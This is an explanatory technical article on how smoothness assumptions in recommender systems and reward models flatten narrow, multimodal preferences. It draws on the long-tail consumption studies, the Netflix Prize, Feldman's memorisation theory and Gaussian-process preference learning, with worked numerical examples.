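# Smoothness assumptions in machine learning and the difficulty of fitting sharply peaked preferences

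## What do "smooth" and "sharply peaked" mean when a model learns preferences?

A recommender system is software that predicts which songs, films or products a person will like from what that person and others have liked before. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Both have to estimate many preferences that nobody has expressed. Most methods rely on a smoothness assumption, which is that similar inputs have similar outputs. For example, someone who likes one slow piano piece will probably like another. Where the assumption is true, the model needs much less data. Where a person's tastes are narrow and far apart, the model can underestimate how much the person likes their favorites and overestimate how much they like similar things.

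Suppose that all songs lie on a line from 0 to 10, with similar songs side by side. One listener loves two small genres, the first near position 2 and the second near 8, and is indifferent to everything else. Her liking for a song at position x is the sum of two bell curves:

f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)² / (2 × 0.5²)) + exp(−(x − 8)² / (2 × 0.5²))

Each bell has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a song at 2 scores 1.00, a song at 2.5 scores 0.61 and a song at 3 scores only 0.14. At 5 her liking is almost zero. A peak is a small region where the score is much higher than around it, and a curve with two or more separate peaks, like hers, is multimodal. An average listener mildly likes everything around 5. We can represent his liking with a single broad bell centred at 5, with a height of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. His curve is therefore highest at the midpoint between her two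 favourite genres, where hers is lowest.

### Smoothness as a bound on slope

In symbols, the smoothness assumption is that x ≈ y generally implies f(x) ≈ f(y). Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, call this the "most basic prior" in machine learning, a prior being an assumption that a learner starts from before it has any data. To make "≈" precise, mathematicians use a Lipschitz bound:

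|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × |x − y| for every pair x, y

The output may change by at most K, the Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance between the inputs. If the function has a slope everywhere, K caps the steepness of that slope. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, prefer this Lipschitz definition of smoothness to the textbook one, which is based only on how many times a function can be differentiated. Differentiability is a very local property, whereas the Lipschitz bound covers the whole space and lets the modeller choose how to measure distance.

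Both listeners' curves are smooth in the textbook sense, but their Lipschitz constants differ by a factor of eight. Her curve's steepest slope is about 1.21, half a unit from each peak, while his is about 0.15. If a method fitting her curve allowed no slope above 0.15 and gave the song at 2 its full score of 1, it would have to give the song at 5 at least 0.55, although she has no interest in that song. It could avoid this only by scoring the song at 2 far too low. "Sharply peaked" is therefore a relative term. A peak is sharp when it is narrow compared with the method's bandwidth, the distance over which the method averages or shares information between examples.

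Researchers on recommender systems also use other measures of smoothness. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, links each item to its most similar neighbours and adds up the squared differences in liking across the links, giving more weight to closer pairs. Every link counts towards this total, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends only on the pair with the steepest change. If the songs are evenly spaced along the line, the total for the listener with two peaks is about 32 times the other listener's. Kirshenboim, Shkuri and colleagues (2026), in *UNISON*, limit how fast the slope may change. They assume that a smooth function can approximate each user's preferences, and from this they prove that a linear score comes within a certain error of the true one. The error bound grows with the curvature of the user's preferences, so the guarantee is weakest for someone like the listener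 with two peaks. No straight line is high at 2, low at 5 and high again at 8, so a linear score can fit her preferences only if the model first rearranges the songs.

### Why a learner has to assume something

Without prior assumptions, data cannot determine a function's output for inputs that have not been observed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Suppose a function has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and three observations show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The other 16 inputs remain open, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the observations. For input 0, each of the 19 possible outputs is given by exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions. Most people would guess that input 0 gives 0, but that guess relies on a preference for the simple rule, which comes from outside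 the data, because the three observations alone do not favour any output.

The result is one of the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a well-known version for supervised learning, learning from examples with known answers. For any two algorithms, there are in a certain sense as many problems where the first does better on unseen cases as where the second does. This holds even if one algorithm picks the method that did best on held-back data and the other picks the method that did worst.

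A learner has to assume something about the function it is fitting, and a rugged function that is hard to learn by assuming smoothness may be easy to learn under a different assumption. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux) gives the example of a sine wave with many oscillations. A learner that relies on smoothness alone needs examples for all the ups and downs, but one that favours functions with short computer programs could find the wave from few examples, because its program is one line long.

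Smoothness has become the usual assumption about preferences because it reduces the number of ratings a model needs. Content-based recommenders assume, in Valko's words, that "users prefer similar items similarly". They can hardly avoid this assumption, since a film service that asked new customers to rate every film before suggesting one would be of little value. In *Spectral Bandits for Smooth Graph Functions with Applications in Recommender Systems*, Kocák, Valko and colleagues (2026) found on real recommendation data that tens of ratings were enough for a good estimate of a user's preferences over thousands of items. This result concerns the estimate as a whole, which can be good over thousands of films and still miss a narrow preference.

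### How the assumption enters a model

Training a model means adjusting it to make a loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A simple example is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Rafalab's *Conditional Expectations and Smoothing* explains that predicting the average minimises this loss. If two people look identical to the model and one gives a song five stars while the other gives it one, the best prediction for both is three stars, even though neither of them gave that rating.

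Regularisation is any penalty or constraint that pushes a model towards simpler or smaller solutions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with a polynomial whose loss has two parts, the misfit to the data and a penalty that grows steeply with the power of x. The model can still draw a very wiggly curve, but the penalty means it uses the high powers only when it needs them to fit the data. *Fit without fear* (2021) describes a stricter version, which is to take the smoothest of all the functions that fit the data perfectly. Rosca and colleagues point out that several standard training techniques also smooth the result, though their inventors usually had other aims. These include weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and early stopping (ending training before the fit is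 perfect).

The usual way to think about how much to smooth, set out in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), is to split the expected squared error into three parts: noise, which no model can remove; bias, the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many training runs; and variance, the amount by which predictions differ from one run to the next. A model that can draw only broad curves has high bias because it misses the peaks at 2 and 8 every time. If the model instead bends to pass through every rating, it has high variance, because it finds peaks wherever the listener happened to be in a good mood, and those places change with each sample of songs. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) similarly describes how too much smoothness reduces a network's capacity to fit, while too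 little lets it overfit, learning chance features of its training data.

A model places real songs in a space rather than on a line. It gives each song an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a person, item or text as a point in that space. "Near" then means near in that space, so how well the smoothness assumption holds depends on the placement. *Breaking the Grid* (2026), on learning to choose among very many actions, assumes that the value of a recommendation varies smoothly over the item embeddings, but the recommender environment in its experiments is irregular and breaks this assumption. The number of peaks in the listener's preferences also depends on the placement. If an embedding put her two genres next to each other, she would have one peak, and if it scattered the songs of each genre, she would have dozens.

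### Three things that can have peaks

When people call preferences "peaked" or "polarised" they may be talking about any of three different curves.

One is a single person's liking across items, the curve f above. Marketing researchers have long described it with an ideal point, the position of the product a person would like most, with liking falling as products get further from it. Sudhir, Lee and Steckel warn in *A Multiple Ideal Point Model* that assuming one ideal point may be misleading, since a household can contain several people, and one person can want variety or different things on different occasions. Recent data also suggest that one point may be too few. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) divided the products in an electronics dataset into 64 clusters and reports that most users had at least three interests. That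 count depends on how the products are clustered, and a camera and its memory card could end up in different clusters.

The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a real user who resembles the listener with two peaks, with a video history mainly about vehicles and cooking. The next video the user responded to was about vehicles. A method that matches users directly to items predicted a point between the two interests, and its similarity to that video was only 0.199, where 1 is a perfect match. X-Rec generates several guesses, and its closest scored 0.942. This is one case, chosen as an illustration, and a system with several guesses has more chances to come close. But it shows a working method placing a real person at the equivalent of position 5.

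The spread of tastes across people is a different curve. Its horizontal axis can be the same line of songs, but its height is the number of people whose favourite lies at each position. *An Ideal-Point Probabilistic Choice Model for Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates this kind of curve, called a distribution of ideal points, from aggregate data. If half the public loves songs near 2 and the other half loves songs near 8, the curve has two peaks, even though each person has only one favourite genre.

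Ratings of a single item can also be widely spread. Sun (2012), in *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?*, gives the counts for the vampire novel *Breaking Dawn* on Amazon in May 2010: 2,460 readers gave it five stars, 673 four, 441 three, 499 two and 1,059 one. The average was about three and a half stars, yet few readers gave it three. In Sun's model, a person at distance x from a product gets enjoyment v − t × x from it, where v is the product's quality and t is how much enjoyment falls per unit of distance. A product with a high t is a niche product, which some people love and others hate. Here t is the Lipschitz constant again, this time measured across people. However, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, studied more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms and found strong polarity on most of them, in part because people with extreme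 opinions are more likely to write a review, so the two peaks in the *Breaking Dawn* ratings may exaggerate how divided its readers were.

A method can fit one of these curves and miss another. A model that assigns each listener a single ideal point can describe a public split between 2 and 8 very well, but it cannot describe one woman who loves both. If every listener were exactly like her, they would all agree in rating a song at 2 highly, even though each person's own curve would have two peaks. A histogram of ratings for the song at 2 can show that opinion is divided, but not whether the people who like it also love the songs at 8.

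### Four ways to get her wrong

Suppose that a model gives the listener a low, broad curve around 5, much like the average listener's. There are four possible causes:

1. Smoothing. The method shares information over distances wider than her peaks, so her liking for songs at 2 and 8 leaks into the songs between them.
2. Too few dimensions. The model has too little room to describe her. If it can store only one position per person, the position with the smallest squared distance to the songs she loves is 5.
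3. Too little data. She has rated six songs, none of them near 2 or 8, and the model falls back on what most people like.
4. Averaging over people. The model fits one curve to many listeners at once, and hers disappears among the others. *MiCRo* (2025), citing earlier work, describes this problem in reward models that use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard rule for turning scores into choices: a single score function systematically underfits the preferences of a mixed group.

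These causes are hard to tell apart from the curve alone, and they often occur together. A modeller with only six ratings from a listener has good reason to smooth heavily, because a curve that fit those ratings closely would mostly fit their noise. If the curve then fits the listener's preferences poorly, both the lack of ratings and the heavy smoothing may contribute.

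## How common are rare tastes, and what does ignoring them cost?

If few people resembled the listener with two peaks, a model could fit a low, broad curve to her tastes with almost no loss in average accuracy. Such people are hard to count directly because the count depends on how a model places songs in space. Researchers have instead counted how often people choose items that few others choose.

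### How many people like unpopular things

Goel, Broder and colleagues (2010), in *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, analysed five large datasets:

| Source | Items | People | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 17,770 films | 429,541 | 99.5 million ratings |
| Yahoo! Music | 702,896 songs | 2.2 million | 755 million ratings |
| Yahoo! searches | 512 million queries | 57.5 million | 2.6 billion searches |
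| Yahoo! search results | 20.3 million websites | 57.8 million | 2.5 billion clicks |
| Nielsen web browsing | 2.0 million websites | 109,315 | 287 million page views |

They ranked the items in each dataset by popularity and imagined a shop that stocks only the most popular ones. They called a person "p-percent satisfied" if the shop stocks at least p per cent of the items that the person rated, clicked or viewed. With the 3,000 most popular films, about the stock of a large DVD shop, only 11% of Netflix users were 100% satisfied, and 63% were at least 90% satisfied. With the 50,000 most popular songs, 5% of music users were 100% satisfied, and 32% were at least 90% satisfied.

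The 11% is less striking given that the average Netflix user in the data had rated about 232 films, and a single obscure one was enough to fail the test. The 90% threshold is more informative, and by that measure 37% of the film raters and 68% of the song raters gave more than a tenth of their ratings to items outside the shop's stock. About 85% of Netflix users and 91% of Yahoo! Music users gave at least four stars out of five to something outside the stock, and for 32% and 56% of users, respectively, such items made up at least a tenth of everything they rated highly.

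Goel and colleagues then tested whether everyone chooses obscure items equally often. In their null model, each simulated user rated as many films as a real one, choosing at random in proportion to popularity. Only 14% of the simulated users were 90% satisfied by the 3,000 most popular films, against 63% of the real ones. For music, almost no simulated users were 90% satisfied, against 32% of real ones. Films outside the top 3,000 received 13% of all ratings, so if everyone had chosen in the same way, most people would have had more than a tenth of their ratings there. Most real users had less, so a minority must have had considerably more, which means that nearly everyone likes a few obscure things and some people like many.

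These Netflix users might be unusual. Video shops may have disappointed many of them before they joined, and Netflix's recommendations may have steered them towards obscure films. Goel and colleagues raise both objections but report similar patterns in web search and browsing, where neither effect should be large.

A larger problem is that liking unpopular items is different from having narrow tastes. If an obscure romantic comedy closely resembles a famous one, a model that relies on smoothness will predict its ratings well. Someone who loves only the biggest hits of two unrelated genres has two peaks in her preferences, even though everything she plays is popular. The unpopular films were also not especially rare in the data, since those outside the top 3,000 averaged nearly 900 ratings each. The figures show that interest in less popular things is widespread, but not how many people have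 tastes too narrow for a smooth model.

An average can hide the number of people affected. When Goel and colleagues enlarged the imaginary shop from 3,000 films to 3,500, its share of all ratings rose from 87% to 89%, while the share of users who were 90% satisfied rose from 63% to 70%. In web search, increasing coverage from 95% to 96% of all queries raised the share of users who were 90% satisfied from 80% to 86%. A developer who judges a recommender by its average error over all ratings would see little benefit in improving it on the 500 added films.

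### The dispute over the long tail

Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired* magazine, popularised the term "long tail" in 2004 for the many products that each sell little but together sell a lot. He predicted that demand would shift from hits to niche products as the internet made them easier to find. Elberse (2008), in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, argued that the data did not support this prediction. According to CBS News, she found that the top 10% of titles accounted for 78% of plays at the music service Rhapsody and 48% of rentals at the film service Quickflix. Anderson replied, in a response quoted by SmoothSpan Blog (2008), that percentages mislead when catalogues differ in size. Quickflix had 18,000 titles, so its top 10% was 1,800 films. An average Blockbuster shop stocked 3,000 titles, and 30% of Quickflix's rentals came from outside its own top 3,000.

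Elberse also found that customers enjoyed obscure films less than popular ones, and Wilson Quarterly's *the long tail tale* quotes her as calling it "a myth" that people treasure obscure works. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in the Netflix ratings, where more popular films had higher average ratings. In the music data, however, the most obscure songs had slightly higher average ratings than the most popular ones, and songs in between had lower ratings than either. These averages depend on who rates the works. People who rate an obscure song may have gone looking for it, whereas an obscure film on a rental site may reach many people who would never have chosen it in a shop.

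In *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, Tan and Netessine followed Netflix ratings from 2000 to 2005 and found that the top 20% of films increased their share of demand from 86% to 90%. The number of rated films quadrupled in that time, so the top 20% also came to contain about four times as many films. When Tan and Netessine instead counted a fixed number of top and bottom titles, demand for both fell, because viewers spread their choices over a larger catalogue. The paper's 2017 version concludes that wider choice draws demand away from every title, but less from hits than from niche films.

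Much of this dispute is about the share of demand that goes to hits, but that share can be large even if many people sometimes choose niche items. Tan and Netessine used largely the same Netflix ratings as Goel and colleagues. If the top fifth of films receives 90% of the ratings and the average user has rated 232 films, about 23 of that user's films come from the other four-fifths. The two studies differ more on who watches niche films. Tan and Netessine conclude that they are watched mostly by a small group of heavy viewers. Goel and colleagues agree that heavy users as a group tend more towards niche items, but they found only a weak correlation (0.2 for films and 0.1 for music) between how much a person rates and how obscure that person's typical choice is. All of these data are from 2009 or earlier, except any added in the 2017 version, and recommender systems may have changed people's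 habits since then.

### Same average, different audiences

Ratings for some popular items are hard to predict because the items divide their audience. Suppose 100 people rate two films. For the first film, 50 people give five stars and 50 give one. For the second, 25 give two stars, 50 give three and 25 give four. Both films average three stars. If a model predicts three stars for everyone, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 2 stars for the first film and 0.7 for the second. A service that recommends only films with a predicted rating above four would not recommend the first film to any of the 50 people who love it.

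The best-known real case comes from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict users' film ratings more accurately than the company's own system. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, recounts that Len Bertoni, a leading contestant, was usually within 0.8 stars on ordinary hits but missed by an average of 1.2 on *Napoleon Dynamite*, a 2004 cult comedy. The other films on his list of the 25 hardest to predict, including *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Lost in Translation*, were also polarising. After the contest, Slee downloaded the winning entry's predictions and found a typical error of 1.19 stars for *Napoleon Dynamite*, the highest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings.

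*Napoleon Dynamite* had 116,362 ratings, so the models had plenty of data about the film. But viewers' ratings of other films evidently weren't enough to predict reliably whether each viewer would like or dislike it. Perhaps no other film appealed to quite the same sense of humour, or perhaps people's reactions depended on something that ratings do not record, such as whom they watched it with. We cannot tell from the winning entry's error which explanation is right.

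Readers can also disagree about a whole kind of writing. Some studies have found that people prefer AI stories to human ones, and others have found the opposite. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the emotion varies, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to their models. One group, mostly non-experts, prioritized readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. If these preferences are real, a panel's average verdict on AI fiction depends largely on who is on it. However, each dataset used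 only one kind of reader, so the critics and lay readers judged different stories, and some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories.

### Why a learner may have to memorise single examples

Many thousands of people loved *Napoleon Dynamite*, but other tastes may appear only once in the training data. The usual advice is to smooth over such isolated cases, since they may be errors. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that following this advice can make a model less accurate. He defines a model as having memorised an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but would probably have got it wrong without it.

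His model divides the data into subpopulations, groups of examples similar enough that learning one helps with the others. In a collection of bird photographs, one subpopulation might be close-ups of owls. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and the learner starts with no information about which are which. It cannot predict a subpopulation's label reliably until it has seen at least one member.

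Take a music service with n = 10,000 training examples, and suppose that 10% of all listening comes from tastes that each have a frequency of 1/n. There are then 1,000 such tastes, and each has an expected count of one in the training data. The chance that a particular taste appears exactly once is

n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

About 370 of the 1,000 tastes therefore appear once, another 370 never appear, and 260 appear at least twice. The tastes that appear once account for 37% of 10%, or 3.7%, of future listening. A learner that does not fit single examples loses up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. The loss is smaller if its guesses for these tastes are sometimes right by chance. With yes-or-no labels and random guessing, it would be about 1.8 points.

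Tastes with a frequency near 1/n matter most because they are rare enough to appear only once but common enough to come up again. A taste ten times as common would almost always appear several times, so the learner wouldn't have to rely on a single example to fit it. A taste with a frequency of one in 100 million would probably never come up again, so memorising it would gain nothing.

A learning algorithm cannot distinguish the useful single examples from the useless ones. In one of Feldman's cases, half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and the other half from far rarer ones with frequency 1/n². In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 1,840 subpopulations of the first kind and 5,000 of the second appear exactly once, so only 27% of the single examples are worth fitting. If the frequencies were known, the algorithm could ignore the other 73% with almost no loss of accuracy.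 Without them, the best policy is to memorise all 6,840, since skipping the useful ones would reduce accuracy. Memorising the useless ones does no harm because the labels in this model are correct.

Feldman's theorem states the cost in general:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. If α stands for a subpopulation's frequency and E for an average over all the subpopulations, then

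τ = E[α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The factor α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in the data, so τ is an average of α that gives more weight to subpopulations likely to appear once. Feldman calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. In a task with ten classes, a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15%. The penalty depends on the shape of the tail, and it almost vanishes if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, even when single examples make up a large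 part of the data.

Memorising one example helps only if it also changes the predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this condition coupling and describes it as a more abstract version of the smoothness conditions in earlier theory. For instance, a method that copies the label of the nearest training example meets the condition if each subpopulation forms a tight cluster. The theorem therefore relies on smoothness over short distances. A single "like" near position 2 should raise the scores of other songs near 2 and leave those at 5 unchanged, which requires a bandwidth no wider than the peak.

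Limiting memorisation raises error more for some groups than for others. Regularisation, model compression, and privacy methods that restrict how much any one example can affect the model all limit memorisation. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Under the same limit on memorisation, error rises by 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. A service that trained on both groups together would report an average rise of less than two points, since the smaller group supplies only a sixth of the data.

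### Tests of the theory

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on image classification. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on portions of CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes. To estimate memorisation of each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Measuring memorisation directly, by retraining a network without each example in turn, would have taken millions of training runs.

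About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the example raised the chance of predicting its label by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples. The memorised examples were more useful than average, although the difference is modest for a third of the dataset.

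The theory also predicts that some memorised examples will each improve accuracy on a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, in which memorising a training image substantially improved accuracy on a test image. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 different test images, of which 1,298 were strongly affected by only one training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

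Some of these pairs are artefacts. Feldman and Zhang report that the strongest effects, above 40 points, nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. A recommender would gain little from recognising the same song twice. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those involved similar-looking images from different series.

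Later work has extended the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021) that in some tasks any sufficiently accurate learner must store even the irrelevant details of many examples. This is because a single example of a group doesn't show which features define it. For instance, if a listener has liked one Portuguese ballad, the reason could be the language, the tempo or the singer, so a model has to retain all three. The proof assumes that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language or images. The assumption probably fits musical genres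 poorly too, since many borrow from each other.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) questions whether Feldman and Zhang's score measures memorisation. It instead measures how accurately a network predicts random labels, which the network can learn only by memorising them. On CIFAR-100 the two measures did not correlate. One reason is that when two training images are nearly identical to each other and unlike all the rest, both get a low score even if the network has memorised them, because removing one leaves the other in place. The paper concludes that reducing memorisation and improving accuracy on new data are not directly linked. This weakens the general claim that networks need to memorise. But Feldman's theorem is about examples with no near-duplicate, and the fall in accuracy on the 888 test images holds whether or not the score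 measures memorisation.

These experiments used images, where people usually agree on the right label. In a recommender, a subpopulation would be a group of similar listeners paired with a group of similar songs, and the right label can change with a listener's mood. The theory's prediction for preferences therefore depends heavily on how noisy the labels are.

### When a rare taste looks like a mistake

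Feldman's argument still holds when some labels are noisy. If a subpopulation has only one example and its recorded label is still the most likely one, fitting that label remains the best policy, though the expected gain shrinks as the label becomes less certain. In a common subpopulation, where the other examples show what the label should be, memorising a wrong label can do harm. Feldman notes that most benchmark datasets have little noise and that their errors are mostly on unusual examples, which favours memorisation.

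With high label noise, the advice can reverse. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) describes networks that memorised their training labels when 80% of the labels were noisy, even with dropout or weight decay. The paper's training method improved accuracy on new data by limiting how much information about the noise the network's parameters could hold. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem because the tests included datasets such as MNIST, which has thousands of examples of each handwritten digit, so a network could usually infer the right label from similar images.

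For preferences, the choice depends on whether the single record or the model's general rule is more reliable. Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time about whether someone will like a song, and 10% of recorded likes and dislikes are wrong. If a recorded "like" contradicts the rule, the chance that it is genuine is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

and the model should fit it. If 30% of the records are wrong, the chance drops to 37% and the model should keep to the rule. With yes-or-no labels and errors equally likely in both directions, a single record should override the rule only when it is the more reliable of the two.

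Ratings can be unreliable. Slee describes how Gavin Potter, a Netflix Prize contestant, found that people's ratings depend on what they have just rated. A viewer might give *Blade Runner* five stars after several good films, but only four or even three after several bad ones. Shared household accounts add further errors, since one person's favourite film can appear as another's.

Researchers have tried to separate rare cases from errors by looking at more than the label. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing theory for treating unusual but valid examples and noisy ones alike, and warn that methods for suppressing noise can discard both. One of the checks they describe from earlier work is to train several models and compare their predictions for an example. The models should agree more often on a valid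 rare example than on an outlier. This could help when an example's features carry some information about its label, but they carry none in Feldman's simplest model.

A rare taste is harder to tell from a wrong rating when the only evidence of it is one rating. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), which extends Feldman's framework to wrong labels, finds that errors on common examples do more damage overall but are easier to correct. It also proves that existing methods of handling noise can have a substantial probability of failing on rare examples. When a taste appears only once, methods that check a label against similar examples have no comparison to make. A second rating from the same listener, for another song near 2, would give them one.

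## Why does smoothing flatten a narrow peak, and how much data brings it back?

A simple way to predict how much someone will like a song is to average their ratings of the songs most like it. Suppose the listener with two peaks rates one song at each whole number from 0 to 10, and her ratings match her true liking. She gives 1 to the song at 2 and 0.135 to its neighbours at 1 and 3. If we average the three nearest ratings, the prediction for a new song at 2 is (1 + 0.135 + 0.135) / 3 ≈ 0.42. If we average the five nearest, it is 0.25.

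This is the k-nearest-neighbours method, and its bandwidth grows with k. A large k lowers the peak but also reduces noise. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) gives the variance of the error in the average as v/k, where v is the variance of the random error in each rating. With k = 1 the peak keeps its full height, but the estimate also includes the whole of any mistake the listener made in that one rating.

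Kernel smoothing replaces the sharp cut-off after k neighbours with weights that fade with distance. If yᵢ is the rating of the song at position xᵢ, the prediction at x is

f̂(x) = Σ w(x − xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(x − xᵢ), where w(u) = exp(−u² / (2h²))

Here h is the bandwidth. A song at distance h counts 61% as much as one at x, and one at distance 3h counts about 1% as much.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Before any ratings arrive, it treats the listener's liking for any two songs as correlated, with a correlation of exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)), where the lengthscale ℓ acts as the bandwidth. Ratings then rule out some curves and make others more likely. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, gives the average of the curves that remain:

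f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

In this formula, y is the list of ratings, k(x) holds the correlations between the new song and each rated song, K holds the correlations among the rated songs, σ² is the variance of the rating errors, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is still a weighted sum of ratings. For example, if the only rating is y for the song at 2, with a lengthscale of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the formula predicts 0.80y at 2, 0.49y at 3 and 0.01y at 5. The matrix inverse prevents two ratings of nearly identical songs from counting twice. It also lets the curve pass exactly through every rating when the ratings contain no errors, so a Gaussian process can keep a peak that a plain average would lower. When the ratings are noisy, a Gaussian process also shrinks narrow features more than broad ones.

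### What averaging does to the two peaks

With plentiful ratings, kernel smoothing turns a bell curve into a lower and wider bell curve. A peak with standard deviation s comes out with standard deviation √(s² + h²). Since the area under it stays the same, its height changes by a factor of

s / √(s² + h²)

The listener's peaks have s = 0.5. If the songs continue past both ends of the line, so that the edges play no part, her smoothed curve has these values:

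| Bandwidth h | Predicted liking at 2 | Predicted liking at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

At h = 1, the peaks at her favourite songs are less than half their original height, and smoothing has spread the lost height to nearby songs. A song at 3.5, which she hardly likes (0.01), now scores 0.18. The two peaks merge when √(s² + h²) reaches 3, half the distance between them, at h ≈ 2.96. At wider bandwidths, the top recommendation is the song at 5.

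A flattened peak does little harm if it remains the highest point on the curve, because the service will still recommend the right songs first. It does more harm when the listener has both narrow and broad tastes. Suppose she also mildly likes a third kind of music, far from the other two, and this peak has the same shape as the average listener's, with a height of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Smoothing with h = 1 lowers this broad peak only from 0.50 to 0.45, but it lowers her narrow peaks to the same height. With h = 1.5, the broad peak falls to 0.40 and the narrow ones to 0.32, so the service would recommend the third kind of music ahead of the two kinds she loves.

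Smoothing lowers a peak more in higher dimensions. If a song's position consists of d numbers and the peak is equally narrow in every direction, smoothing multiplies the peak's height by the factor d times. With h = 1, her peaks fall to 45% of their height in one dimension, about 9% in three and 0.03% in ten.

### Learning the curve from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two songs they prefer than to give each a score. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to recover a preference curve from such choices. They assume that each item has a hidden score, that the scores follow a Gaussian process, and that a random error disturbs each score when a person compares two items. The chance of preferring A to B is then

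P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form with a logistic curve in place of Φ.

The most probable scores are those that minimise

−Σ ln Φ(zⱼ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

where f is the list of scores and zⱼ is the difference in score between the winner and the loser of comparison j, divided by √2 σ. The first part is small when the scores agree with the person's choices. The second is the smoothness assumption written as a penalty, and it is large for curves that rise and fall over distances much shorter than the lengthscale. Chu and Ghahramani prove that the whole expression is convex, so a standard optimiser won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

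A single comparison shows the effect of the lengthscale. Suppose the listener prefers the song at 2 to the song at 5, and √2 σ = 1. With a lengthscale of 1, the most probable scores are 0.38 at 2, 0.18 at 3 and −0.38 at 5. The score at 8 stays at about zero because there are no data near it. With a lengthscale of 3, the scores are 0.21 at 2, −0.21 at 5 and −0.26 at 8. The downward slope between 2 and 5 now continues to 8, so her other favourite genre scores lower than the song she just rejected.

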